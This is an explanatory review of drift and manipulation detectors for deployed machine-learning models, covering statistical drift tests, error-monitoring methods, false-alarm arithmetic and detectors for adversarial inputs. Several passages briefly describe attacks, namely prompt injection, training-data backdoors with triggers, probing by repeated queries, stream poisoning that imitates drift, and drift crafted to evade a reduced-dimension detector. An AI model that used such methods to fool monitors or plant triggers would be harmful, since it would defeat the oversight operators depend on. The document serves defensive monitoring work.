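# Drift and manipulation detectors for deployed machine-learning models: what they detect and how reliable they are

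## Drift, manipulation and how a detector's errors are counted

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. It works well as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. The model's inputs can change as customers, diseases and prices change, which is called drift, or someone can alter them on purpose to make the model err, which is called manipulation. Drift and manipulation detectors are programs that run beside a model in use. They compute a score from the model's inputs, or from its response to them, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

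A model is deployed once it does real work, even if only part of the time. Tests before deployment mostly take place in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as a main reason to monitor models after deployment.

For example, a lender's model might use a loan application, x, which lists the applicant's age, income and credit history, to predict y, whether the borrower later defaults. The input distribution, P(x), describes how often each kind of application arrives. P(y) is the overall share of defaults, and P(y|x) is the share of defaults among applicants of a given kind. To detect a change in any of these, a detector needs a reference sample that represents normal conditions. This is often part of the training data, or data from a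 period when the model was known to work.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose an advertising campaign brings the lender more young applicants, who repay as reliably as young applicants always did. This is input drift, also called covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A rule that was already the best possible one for every kind of applicant would remain so. Few models have such a rule, and *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that a classifier without one can do worse after covariate shift. For example, a model trained on data from few people under 25 probably has a poor rule for them.

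Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each class, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, more borrowers may default, while defaulters still resemble past defaulters and the others still resemble past good customers. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default, and that 40% of defaulters but only 20% of the rest have a short credit history. Then 18% of borrowers with a short history default. If the overall default rate rises to 20% and those 40% and 20% shares don't change, 33% of borrowers with a short history default, but the share of all borrowers with a short history rises only from 22% to 24%. A detector that monitored only credit histories would find little change, although the default risk for borrowers with a short history had nearly doubled.

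The loan case is a slightly awkward example of label shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey that treats "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift" as synonyms for label shift, limits the term to problems where the outcome being predicted causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. During a pandemic, for example, the same cough is more likely to be caused by the disease than it was before.

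In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. For example, a lender may get the same kinds of applicants as before, but they now default more often, perhaps because interest rates have gone up. If P(x) hasn't changed, no detector that reads only applications can find the drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes this case, in which the data without labels have the same distribution before and after the drift. The lender could instead compare predictions with actual defaults, but those take months to appear. According to earlier work cited by Rao and colleagues, the correct answers for a deployed model often come late, cost a lot or never arrive.

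Much of the literature on data streams, meaning data that arrive continuously, calls every kind of change "concept drift"; here the term covers only a change in P(y|x). The types of change also overlap, and real changes tend to be mixtures of them. Label shift changes P(y|x) too, as the credit-history figures show, but it leaves the distribution of inputs within each class the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a rating based on income slowly fails as everyone earns more. But if the same income is now less informative about a borrower than it used to be, that is concept drift as well.

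Drifts also differ in speed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes sudden drift, where one distribution replaces another at once, from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states, and gradual drift, where old and new conditions alternate and the old ones grow rarer. Earlier conditions can also return, as seasonal ones do. Slow drifts are harder to date and usually harder to detect, because the data change little from one week to the next.

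### Four forms of manipulation

Manipulation means deliberately altering inputs or a data stream in a way that causes a model or its monitor to make errors. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployed model.

The simplest form of manipulation is to alter a single input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it, such as a photograph with a faint added pattern or a loan application with a few entries adjusted to turn a refusal into an approval. The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the model by planting instructions in a text it reads.

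An attacker who cannot look inside the model may send it many queries and study the answers. For example, a dishonest broker could submit the same application a thousand times, changing one field each time. Each query may look ordinary on its own. NIST lists several uses for this kind of query access, including finding adversarial examples and extracting information about the model or its training data.

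To plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, an attacker adds examples with a particular pattern to the training data, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. For example, the added records might all pair a certain employer code with "repaid". The attacker later gets that answer by presenting an input with the pattern. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

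Poisoned data streams threaten models that keep learning after deployment. Korycki and Krawczyk describe an attacker who injects false data that imitate drift. The model may then adapt to a change that never happened or adapt too slowly to a real one. They argue that the drift detectors of the time could not distinguish imitated drift from real drift. Such a failure would be serious because these systems often use the detector to determine when the model should relearn.

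For a detector, the most important difference between drift and manipulation is the number of inputs involved. Drift is a property of many inputs, while manipulation may involve only one. A single applicant aged 19 is not drift, whatever the reference sample looks like. Korycki and Krawczyk call an isolated random oddity in a stream a "blip" and want drift detectors to ignore it. A detector of altered inputs has to flag isolated oddities, since one may be an attack. It also has to decide at once, whereas a drift detector can wait for evidence from another thousand applications. A drift detector cannot replace it, because a hundred altered inputs among a million barely change the input distribution. Probing and stream poisoning do need many inputs, so the detectors for them examine sequences, such as everything one account has sent.

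### The parts of a detector

Every drift or manipulation detector has five parts. The signal is what the detector measures, such as the ages of the last thousand applicants, the model's confidence in its answer, or the wording of a message. The reference is what the signal is compared with. For drift this is the reference sample; for a prompt-injection detector it may be the harmless and hostile texts it learned from. The score turns the comparison into a number, and the threshold turns the number into a yes or no. The response is the action that follows, where someone investigates, the lender retrains the model, or the system blocks the input.

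Surveys of drift detection divide the work in a similar way. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes four stages, starting with retrieving the data and summarizing their main features. It says that if the data have already been chosen, the remaining task is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The last step in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) puts the score on a common scale, often as the p-value of such a test. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) counts the choice of data among the most important factors in detecting drift and says that few researchers study it.

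These schemes leave out the response to an alarm, and organisations seem to neglect it in practice too. In workshops that NIST held in 2025, Rao and colleagues recorded that some participants did not know what their organisation planned to do after detecting an anomaly. The omission matters because the harm from a false alarm depends almost entirely on the response.

### The error measures

The detection rate is the share of real drifts, or of manipulated inputs, that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs, or of normal batches, that raise one. A lower threshold increases both, so a detector with fewer false alarms may simply miss more attacks. The two rates are therefore meaningful only together, when they come from the same detector at the same threshold on the same data. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) sets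 this condition for any useful comparison of intrusion detectors.

Drift detectors need two further measures because they run repeatedly. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of a drift and the first alarm. Mean time between false alarms is the average time from one false alarm to the next under normal conditions. If a detector tests one batch a day with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the tests are independent, it raises a false alarm about every 100 days. Monitoring 200 models this way produces an average of two false alarms a day.

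A drift alarm can be correct but useless. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that a change in the inputs alone may trigger costly retraining that the model did not need. Whether such an alarm should count as a success depends on what the operator wanted to know, and the usual measures don't settle the question.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two perfectly.

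### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are manipulated. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs. Under 1% of the 10,089 alarms are true.

If a share b of inputs is bad, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then precision, the share of alarms that are true, is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, f matters most. In the example, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lower false-positive rates raise precision far more, as the table shows for the same traffic and a constant detection rate of 90%. The last column assumes that an analyst checks 12 alerts an hour. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) takes this rate from earlier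 work.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 16 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 8 |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion record, a third of its alarms are false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% are false at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach a rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions, and expected a security officer to learn quickly to ignore the alarms. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting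 any rare event.

The base-rate effect also appears in practice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attacks that misuse legitimate tools already present on a computer. When run on live commands from numerous clients, the detector produced far more false positives than expected, which the paper attributes to the base rate. The paper still advises against pushing the false-positive rate down regardless of the consequences, because that means missing more attacks, and favors having analysts sift the alarms.

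Whether that advice is sensible depends on how the system responds to an alarm. In the example above, an alarm raises the chance that an input is manipulated from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That increase is very useful if the next step is an automatic check that uses little compute. If people review every alarm, the work requires about 105 analysts on eight-hour days, as the table shows. If the system blocks every flagged input, nearly 10,000 legitimate inputs a day go unanswered.

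Published figures also need careful reading, because the names of the measures are not standard. Erbacher found papers on intrusion detection that use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of normal events flagged (1% for the detector in the example), the share of alarms that are false (99%), the share of attacks missed (10%), or the average of the first and third of these (5.5%).

The AUROC does not help with this, because it does not depend on the base rate. If the ROC curve is concave, a detector that reaches 90% detection at 1% false positives has an AUROC of at least 0.945, which looks excellent. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show the same effect on artificial data with one attack per 100 normal events. There, 99% detection at 1% false positives gives 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. More than half of the 30 security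 papers they reviewed used unsuitable performance measures at least in part.

The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Two detectors for the traffic above could both have an AUROC of 0.75 but differ widely in false alarms. The first scores half of the manipulated inputs above every normal input and cannot distinguish the other half from normal ones. The second spreads the scores of all manipulated inputs evenly over the upper half of the normal range. At a threshold that catches 50 of the 100 manipulated inputs, the first raises no false alarms and the second raises about 250,000 a day.

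An operator therefore cannot judge from the AUROC alone whether a detector is usable. Arp and colleagues still find it useful for comparing methods, but recommend computing the area only up to a false-positive rate that is acceptable for the application, and discussing false positives in relation to the base rate. In the example, a team that can check 200 alarms a day needs to consider only the part of the curve with false-positive rates up to about 0.01%.

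## How drift detectors work

What a drift detector monitors largely determines which drifts it can find. Some detectors compare new inputs with the reference sample, either one feature at a time or all features together. Others compare the model's answers on new inputs with its answers on the reference sample. A third group counts the model's mistakes, which requires knowing the correct answers.

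### One feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI) compares the distribution of a single feature, such as income, in the new data and in the reference sample. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call it the most widely used measure of its kind in credit scoring. An analyst sorts the applicants into bins, works out each bin's share of the total in both samples, and adds up one term per bin:

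PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share / reference share)

Suppose low, middle and high earners made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the reference sample and now make up 40%, 30% and 30% of applicants.

| Income bin | Reference share | New share | Difference | ln(new / reference) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
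| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term can be negative, and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. Both shares moved by ten percentage points, but the high earners contribute nearly twice as much as the low earners because the same change is larger relative to a smaller bin. The separate terms also show which bins changed. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) uses a breakdown of this kind to trace a drift to particular categories.

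The detector raises an alarm when the PSI passes a fixed value. For example, Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, used a threshold of 0.2 and ten bins that each held a tenth of the reference sample. According to *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (2026), analysts commonly use the index to compare credit risk models as well as to check the features that go into them.

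The bins cause most of the PSI's problems. The index doesn't change when values move within a bin, so if the top bin holds everyone who earns over 100,000, it makes no difference whether they earn 110,000 or 400,000. With a single bin, the PSI is always zero. If a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, the formula is undefined, and du Pisanie and colleagues treat the result as infinite. A single applicant from a new region could therefore set off an alarm. Ba says that the usual remedies are to drop that bin's term or to merge bins until none is empty, and that neither is satisfactory.

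Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small. The PSI is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the new distribution departs from the old one and the old from the new. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution departs from the average of the two. A bin's average share is zero only if its share is zero in both distributions, so a bin that is empty in one of them doesn't make the result infinite. The result never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

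The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. For every possible income z, the detector computes the share of applicants who earn z or less, once in the reference sample and once in the new data. The distance is the largest gap between these two shares:

KS = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_ref(z)|

If 50% of the reference applicants but only 40% of the new ones earn 30,000 or less, and no other income threshold gives a larger gap, the KS distance is 0.1. A statistical test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large in samples of this size, and the detector raises an alarm if the probability is low.

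*The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025) shows mathematically that the KS distance grows in proportion to a small shift, while the PSI grows with its square. If the low earners' share in the income example had fallen by five points instead of ten, and the high earners' share had risen by five, the KS distance would be half as large (0.05 instead of 0.1), but the PSI would be only about a quarter as large (0.016 instead of 0.063). A fixed PSI threshold is therefore less sensitive to small shifts than a fixed KS threshold.

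The KS distance also requires values that have an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of the channel through which people apply for credit, which may be a branch, a website, a phone line or a marketing call. Suppose the first two channels each gain five percentage points of all applications and the last two each lose five. If the analyst lists the channels in that order, the KS distance is 0.1. If the list alternates between channels that gain and channels that lose, it is 0.05, although the data are the same. The order doesn't affect the PSI, which is a sum over the categories.

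Du Pisanie and colleagues propose the overlap for audiences who find both scores hard to interpret. It is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the income example, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so 90% of the two distributions coincide.

Single-feature detectors need no labels (correct answers) for the new data, but they need batches large enough to estimate the share of cases in each bin. If a batch of 50 applicants is spread over ten equally common bins, each bin should hold about five people, but chance alone can easily make that three or eight. These detectors can detect input drift and label shift only to the extent that they change the distribution of a monitored feature. In the credit-history example, the default rate doubled, but the share of applicants with a short history rose by only two percentage points.

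An alarm doesn't show why a feature changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two years as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry. The feature has drifted, but the customers are no riskier. Someone has to investigate whether the population changed or only the measurement did.

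These detectors cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Gama (2013) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the mix of incoming news stays the same.

Testing features separately also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants were young and poorly paid, and the other half were older and well paid. Among new applicants, half are young and well paid, and half are older and poorly paid. Each age group and each pay group still makes up 50% of applicants, so PSI and KS are zero for both features, even though no past applicant had either of the new combinations of age and pay.

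### All features together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such changes by measuring how similar whole inputs are to each other. It uses a kernel, a function that gives 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use a common choice, in which ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs and σ determines how quickly similarity fades:

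similarity(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

MMD² = (average similarity within the old data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new data)

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old and a new input are on average as similar as two old ones, and the score is close to zero. In the age and pay example, suppose 0 means young or poorly paid, 1 means older or well paid, and σ is 1. Two randomly chosen past applicants are identical half of the time and then have similarity 1. Otherwise they differ in both features and have similarity e⁻², or 0.14. The average similarity is 0.57 among past applicants and the same among new ones. A past and a new applicant always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.40, whereas both single-feature scores were zero.

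The detector usually runs a permutation test to decide whether a score is high enough for an alarm. It pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the score for each split. Random splits contain no drift, so their scores show what chance alone produces.

MMD has two practical weaknesses. It compares every input with every other, so ten times as much data means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new inputs for this reason, and Singh compared new batches with a subset of 2,000 reference inputs. The result also depends on σ. The score barely responds to drift if σ is so large that all inputs look alike, or so small that no two different inputs do. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the inputs, a convention that may suit the wrong scale. If only one of 50 features drifts, the other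 49 contribute most of the distance between any two inputs and can hide the change.

Least-squares density difference (LSDD) measures drift as the squared gap between the two distributions, added up over all possible inputs:

LSDD = ∫ (p_new(x) − p_ref(x))² dx

Here p(x) is the density, which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. LSDD uses least squares to fit a weighted sum of kernels directly to the difference between the two densities. Estimating each density separately and then subtracting would compound their errors. As with MMD, a permutation test can determine whether the score is larger than chance would explain.

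For categories, the integral becomes a sum of squared differences. The income shares above give (−0.1)² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. The equal changes in the large and small bins count equally, unlike in the PSI. Squaring also gives little weight to changes spread thinly over many values. If 2% of a lender's applicants now come from a new group whose incomes and ages vary widely, they raise the density only slightly at any one point, and the squared differences are close to zero. LSDD could miss such a group even if the model works badly for its members.

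A domain classifier detects drift by trying to tell old inputs from new ones. An analyst labels every reference input "old" and every recent input "new", trains a classifier on half of the data, and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than guessing. Suppose the test half contains 500 old and 500 new inputs, and the classifier labels 560 of the 1,000 correctly. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 560 is strong evidence of drift. Rabanser and colleagues use a test of this kind, while Singh raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.6. Practitioners also call the method adversarial validation, though it involves no attacker.

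The classifier has to be able to learn the change. In the age and pay example, a decision tree could separate past from new applicants perfectly by checking whether age and pay match. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of age and pay could do no better than guess, because neither feature alone distinguishes the two groups. Singh's domain classifier was a logistic regression. A low score can therefore mean either that the data have not drifted or that the classifier was too simple to find the drift.

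Domain classifiers also help people interpret an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues rank the new inputs by how confidently the classifier labels them as new, and show the user the top ones as typical examples of what has changed. Domain classifiers require extra computing because each new batch needs a newly trained classifier, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) point out in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*. They also require enough recent inputs to train on some and test on the rest.

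Images and text have too many dimensions for most of these methods. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Detectors therefore usually reduce each input to fewer numbers first. Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways of reducing images to 32 numbers, including principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the colour images, these 32 numbers retained about 80% of the variation. The test would miss a drift confined to the remaining 20%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could construct such a drift, but think it very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the detector.

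None of these detectors needs correct answers for the new data, and all of them can find input drift, including new combinations of familiar values. Label shift also changes the mix of applicants, as in the credit-history example, though often only faintly, so domain classifiers can sometimes detect it. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt are too strict when they call domain classifiers unsuited to label shift, and suited only to covariate shift, because they say label shift leaves the features unchanged. Like the single-feature detectors, these detectors miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

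### The model's own outputs

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the deployed model on a reference sample and on new inputs, then tests whether the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. It is called black-box because it needs only the model's outputs and no access to its workings. The reference sample should exclude the model's training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have already learned.

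The hard version counts how often the model predicts each class and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts. The soft version uses the KS distance to compare the probabilities the model assigns, one class at a time, which retains more information. If a lender's model used to give most applicants a 20% risk of default and now gives them 45%, it still predicts that they will repay, so only the soft version registers the change.

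Suppose the model predicts default for 70% of defaulters and 10% of good customers. At a default rate of 10%, it flags 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16% of applicants. If the default rate doubles to 20% and defaulters still look like past defaulters, it flags 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. This six-point rise is three times the rise in short credit histories under the same label shift.

The chi-squared test compares each observed count with the count to expect if both samples had the same distribution:

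χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The model flags 160 of 1,000 reference applicants and 220 of 1,000 new ones. If the rate had not changed, the expected count would be 190 in each sample, so χ² is 11.7. Short credit histories appear in 220 of the reference applicants and 240 of the new ones, which gives a χ² of 1.1. Chance alone produces values above 3.8 about one time in 20, so an alarm set at 3.8 would go off for the model's answers but not for the credit histories.

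The method suits label shift because a good model has already combined the features in the way that best separates the classes. A higher default rate causes small changes in age, income and credit history, which the model's output combines into one number. If label shift is the only change, the lender can also calculate the new default rate from the flagged share: (22% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 20%.

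This works only if the model's answers differ between the classes. If it flagged 30% of defaulters and 30% of good customers, it would flag 30% of applicants at any default rate. The general condition, which Rabanser and colleagues repeat from Lipton's work, is an invertible confusion matrix. This matrix records how often the model gives each answer for each true class, and it is invertible if different class frequencies always produce different answer frequencies. A model can meet this condition and still detect shifts poorly. If it flagged 32% of defaulters and 30% of good customers, a doubling of the default rate from 10% to 20% would raise the flagged share by only 0.2 percentage points. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that for some label shifts the test becomes less sensitive as the model's predictive power falls.

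Input drift can also change the model's answers, so an alarm alone does not establish label shift. A lender who applied the formula above after an advertising campaign might get the new default rate wrong. Input drift also goes unnoticed if it doesn't change those answers. In the age and pay example, a model that used only pay would produce the same answers as before. The missed drift is harmless if age has no bearing on default, but not if young, well-paid applicants are riskier than the model predicts.

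Summary figures lose even more information. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case in which drift in one feature raises the predicted risk and drift in another lowers it, so the average prediction hardly changes. An analyst who tracked only that average would wrongly conclude that the applicants had not changed. Comparing the whole distribution of predictions makes this kind of cancellation less likely but does not rule it out.

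Black-box shift detection needs no labels for new inputs and, for a model with few classes, only a few tests. It cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same, because a fixed model gives the same answers to the same inputs even when those answers are no longer right. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt suggest combining it with feature-based detectors, by running both kinds of test or by giving a domain classifier the model's predictions as additional features. The combination covers more kinds of input drift and label shift but still has no information about the true labels.

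### The model's errors

Detectors that monitor the model's errors use y directly. Each time a correct answer arrives, they record 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and they look for a rise in the proportion of 1s. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) describe such a detector as observing drift through the model. They argue that only a rise in errors should trigger an alarm, since nobody needs to act when a model improves.

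The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in industry, adds up the errors in excess of a normal level. Let e be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, p₀ the normal error rate, and k a small allowance for chance. The sum S starts at zero, and after each result the detector computes:

new S = max(0, old S + e − p₀ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose p₀ is 0.1, k is 0.1 and h is 2.5. Each error then adds 0.8 to S and each correct answer subtracts 0.2, but S never falls below zero. In the following series, the model gets worse from the eighth result on.

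| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (e) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The single error at the third result raises S, but four correct answers bring it back to zero. Four of the last six results are errors, which raise S faster than the correct answers lower it, and S passes 2.5 at the thirteenth result. A real system would need a higher threshold, because four chance errors close together would also push S past 2.5.

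Without the floor at zero, a long run of correct answers would push S far below zero, and later errors would take longer to raise an alarm. The allowance k determines which drifts the method can find reliably. Here S tends to rise only if the error rate exceeds p₀ + k, or 20%. If the error rate went from 10% to 15%, S would still tend to fall, and an alarm would require a chance cluster of errors.

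CUSUM requires a known normal error rate, p₀. The Page–Hinkley test replaces p₀ with the average error rate of the series so far. It keeps a running total of e minus that average minus k, with no floor, and raises an alarm when the total has risen more than h above its lowest point. With a constant p₀ instead of the running average, this rule would be equivalent to CUSUM. The operator doesn't have to specify p₀, but if errors increase slowly over months, the average rises with them, and the total may never rise enough to trigger an alarm.

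The drift detection method (DDM) compares the model's current error rate with the best it has achieved. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed it in 2004 for models that keep learning, whose error rate should fall as long as the data do not drift. After i results, DDM computes the share of errors so far, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that share:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

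Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, it stores the two values as p_min and s_min. It then applies two thresholds:

- warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- drift if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

The normal approximation behind these thresholds requires more than 30 results. DDM starts storing examples at the warning level. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the system trains a new model on only the stored examples. If the error rate falls instead, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

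Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 results, and this is its best record. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 30% and the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 50 further results and the alarm after about 104. The new model would have only about 55 examples to learn from, which may be far too few for a model with many features.

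DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period, because pᵢ averages over everything since the last reset. After 1,000 errors in 10,000 results, the same jump to 30% takes about 308 further results to trigger an alarm, three times as many. The thresholds are tighter after 10,000 results, but each new error changes the average much less.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent values, splits it at many different points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages at any split differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the oldest values. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) present it as a way to spare users from guessing how quickly their data will change, and prove bounds on the rates of false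 alarms and missed changes.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of detectors that monitor performance, gives the rule as follows. ADWIN reports a change if the two averages differ by more than 2ε, with

ε = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4W / δ) )

Here W is the number of values in the window, δ controls how readily the detector raises alarms, and 1/m is the sum of 1/n for the two parts, where n is the number of values in each. With δ = 0.002 and two parts of 1,000 results each, the averages must differ by about 25 percentage points. With 10,000 results in each part, eight points are enough. A long stable period makes ADWIN more sensitive to small changes, although a small change still takes many results to confirm. ADWIN can monitor any number with known limits, so an operator without labels could apply it to the model's confidence instead of its errors.

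Error-based detectors can find any drift that makes the model less accurate, and they are the only ones described here that can find concept drift when the inputs stay the same. They can't distinguish between kinds of drift, because an influx of difficult applicants and a change in P(y|x) can produce the same series of errors. They process results one at a time, but they need labels, which often come late. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the model predicts defaults over the next 12 months, so a detection delay of six results, as in the CUSUM series, would come on top of a year's wait for labels.

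Labels may also be missing for the cases that matter. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. If the model begins to reject good customers, those mistakes don't appear in the error series.

A single error rate can also hide large changes. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and a model that used to catch 80% of them now catches none. Its overall error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. Errors may increase for one group of customers and decrease for another, leaving the total unchanged. An operator can run a separate detector for each class or group, but each detector then receives fewer results and takes longer to raise an alarm.

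### The detectors compared

In the table, "labels" means correct answers for new inputs. All the detectors that work without labels miss concept drift if the inputs do not change, so the last column lists only what else they miss.

| Detector | Signal | Drift it can detect | Labels needed | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, KS | Distribution of one feature | Input drift in that feature; label shift if it changes the feature | No | New combinations of familiar values; for PSI, changes within a bin |
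| MMD, LSDD | Similarity or density of whole inputs | Input drift, including new combinations; label shift if it changes the inputs enough | No | Drift in one feature among many; for LSDD, small and widely scattered groups |
| Domain classifier | How well a classifier distinguishes old from new inputs | Same as for MMD and LSDD | No | Changes that the classifier is too simple to learn |
| Black-box shift detection | The model's predicted classes or probabilities | Label shift; input drift that changes the predictions | No | Drift to which the model does not react; most drift if the model is poor |
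| CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, DDM, ADWIN | The model's errors | Any drift that raises the error rate, including concept drift | Yes | Drift whose labels are late or missing; errors in rare classes or small groups |

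## How manipulation detectors work

A drift detector compares whole samples, so one altered input hardly changes its score. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reject an early attempt to find adversarial examples with maximum mean discrepancy because the method needed large sets of altered and normal inputs and could not judge a single one. Manipulation detectors instead look for a trace that an attack leaves in one input, in the model's reaction to it, or in a series of queries. Each detector relies on an assumption about what attackers do and can miss an attack that violates it.

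Most research on altered inputs concerns images. An attacker who can look inside an image classifier can compute, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. Other attacks take many smaller steps, or change only a few pixels by a large amount.

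### Classifiers trained on attacks

The most direct way to detect such images is to train a second classifier on examples of them. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) starts from an ordinary image classifier and uses a known attack to make an altered copy of every training image, which gives a balanced set of normal and altered images. The original classifier is a neural network, made of layers that each compute new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. The detector is a small network that takes the activations of one layer as input and is trained to output the probability that the image is altered. The original classifier's weights stay frozen during this training, so its outputs don't change.

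Xu and colleagues describe an alternative that adds "adversarial" to the model's list of classes. This requires retraining the model and makes it less accurate on normal images.

Both versions assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the training set. Meng and Chen (2017) argue in *MagNet* that this forces the defender to guess what the attacker will do. They point out that the branching detector flagged many normal images when trained on slightly altered ones, and missed slight alterations when trained on heavily altered images. A lender's classifier trained on applications with inflated incomes might likewise learn nothing about applications with invented employment histories.

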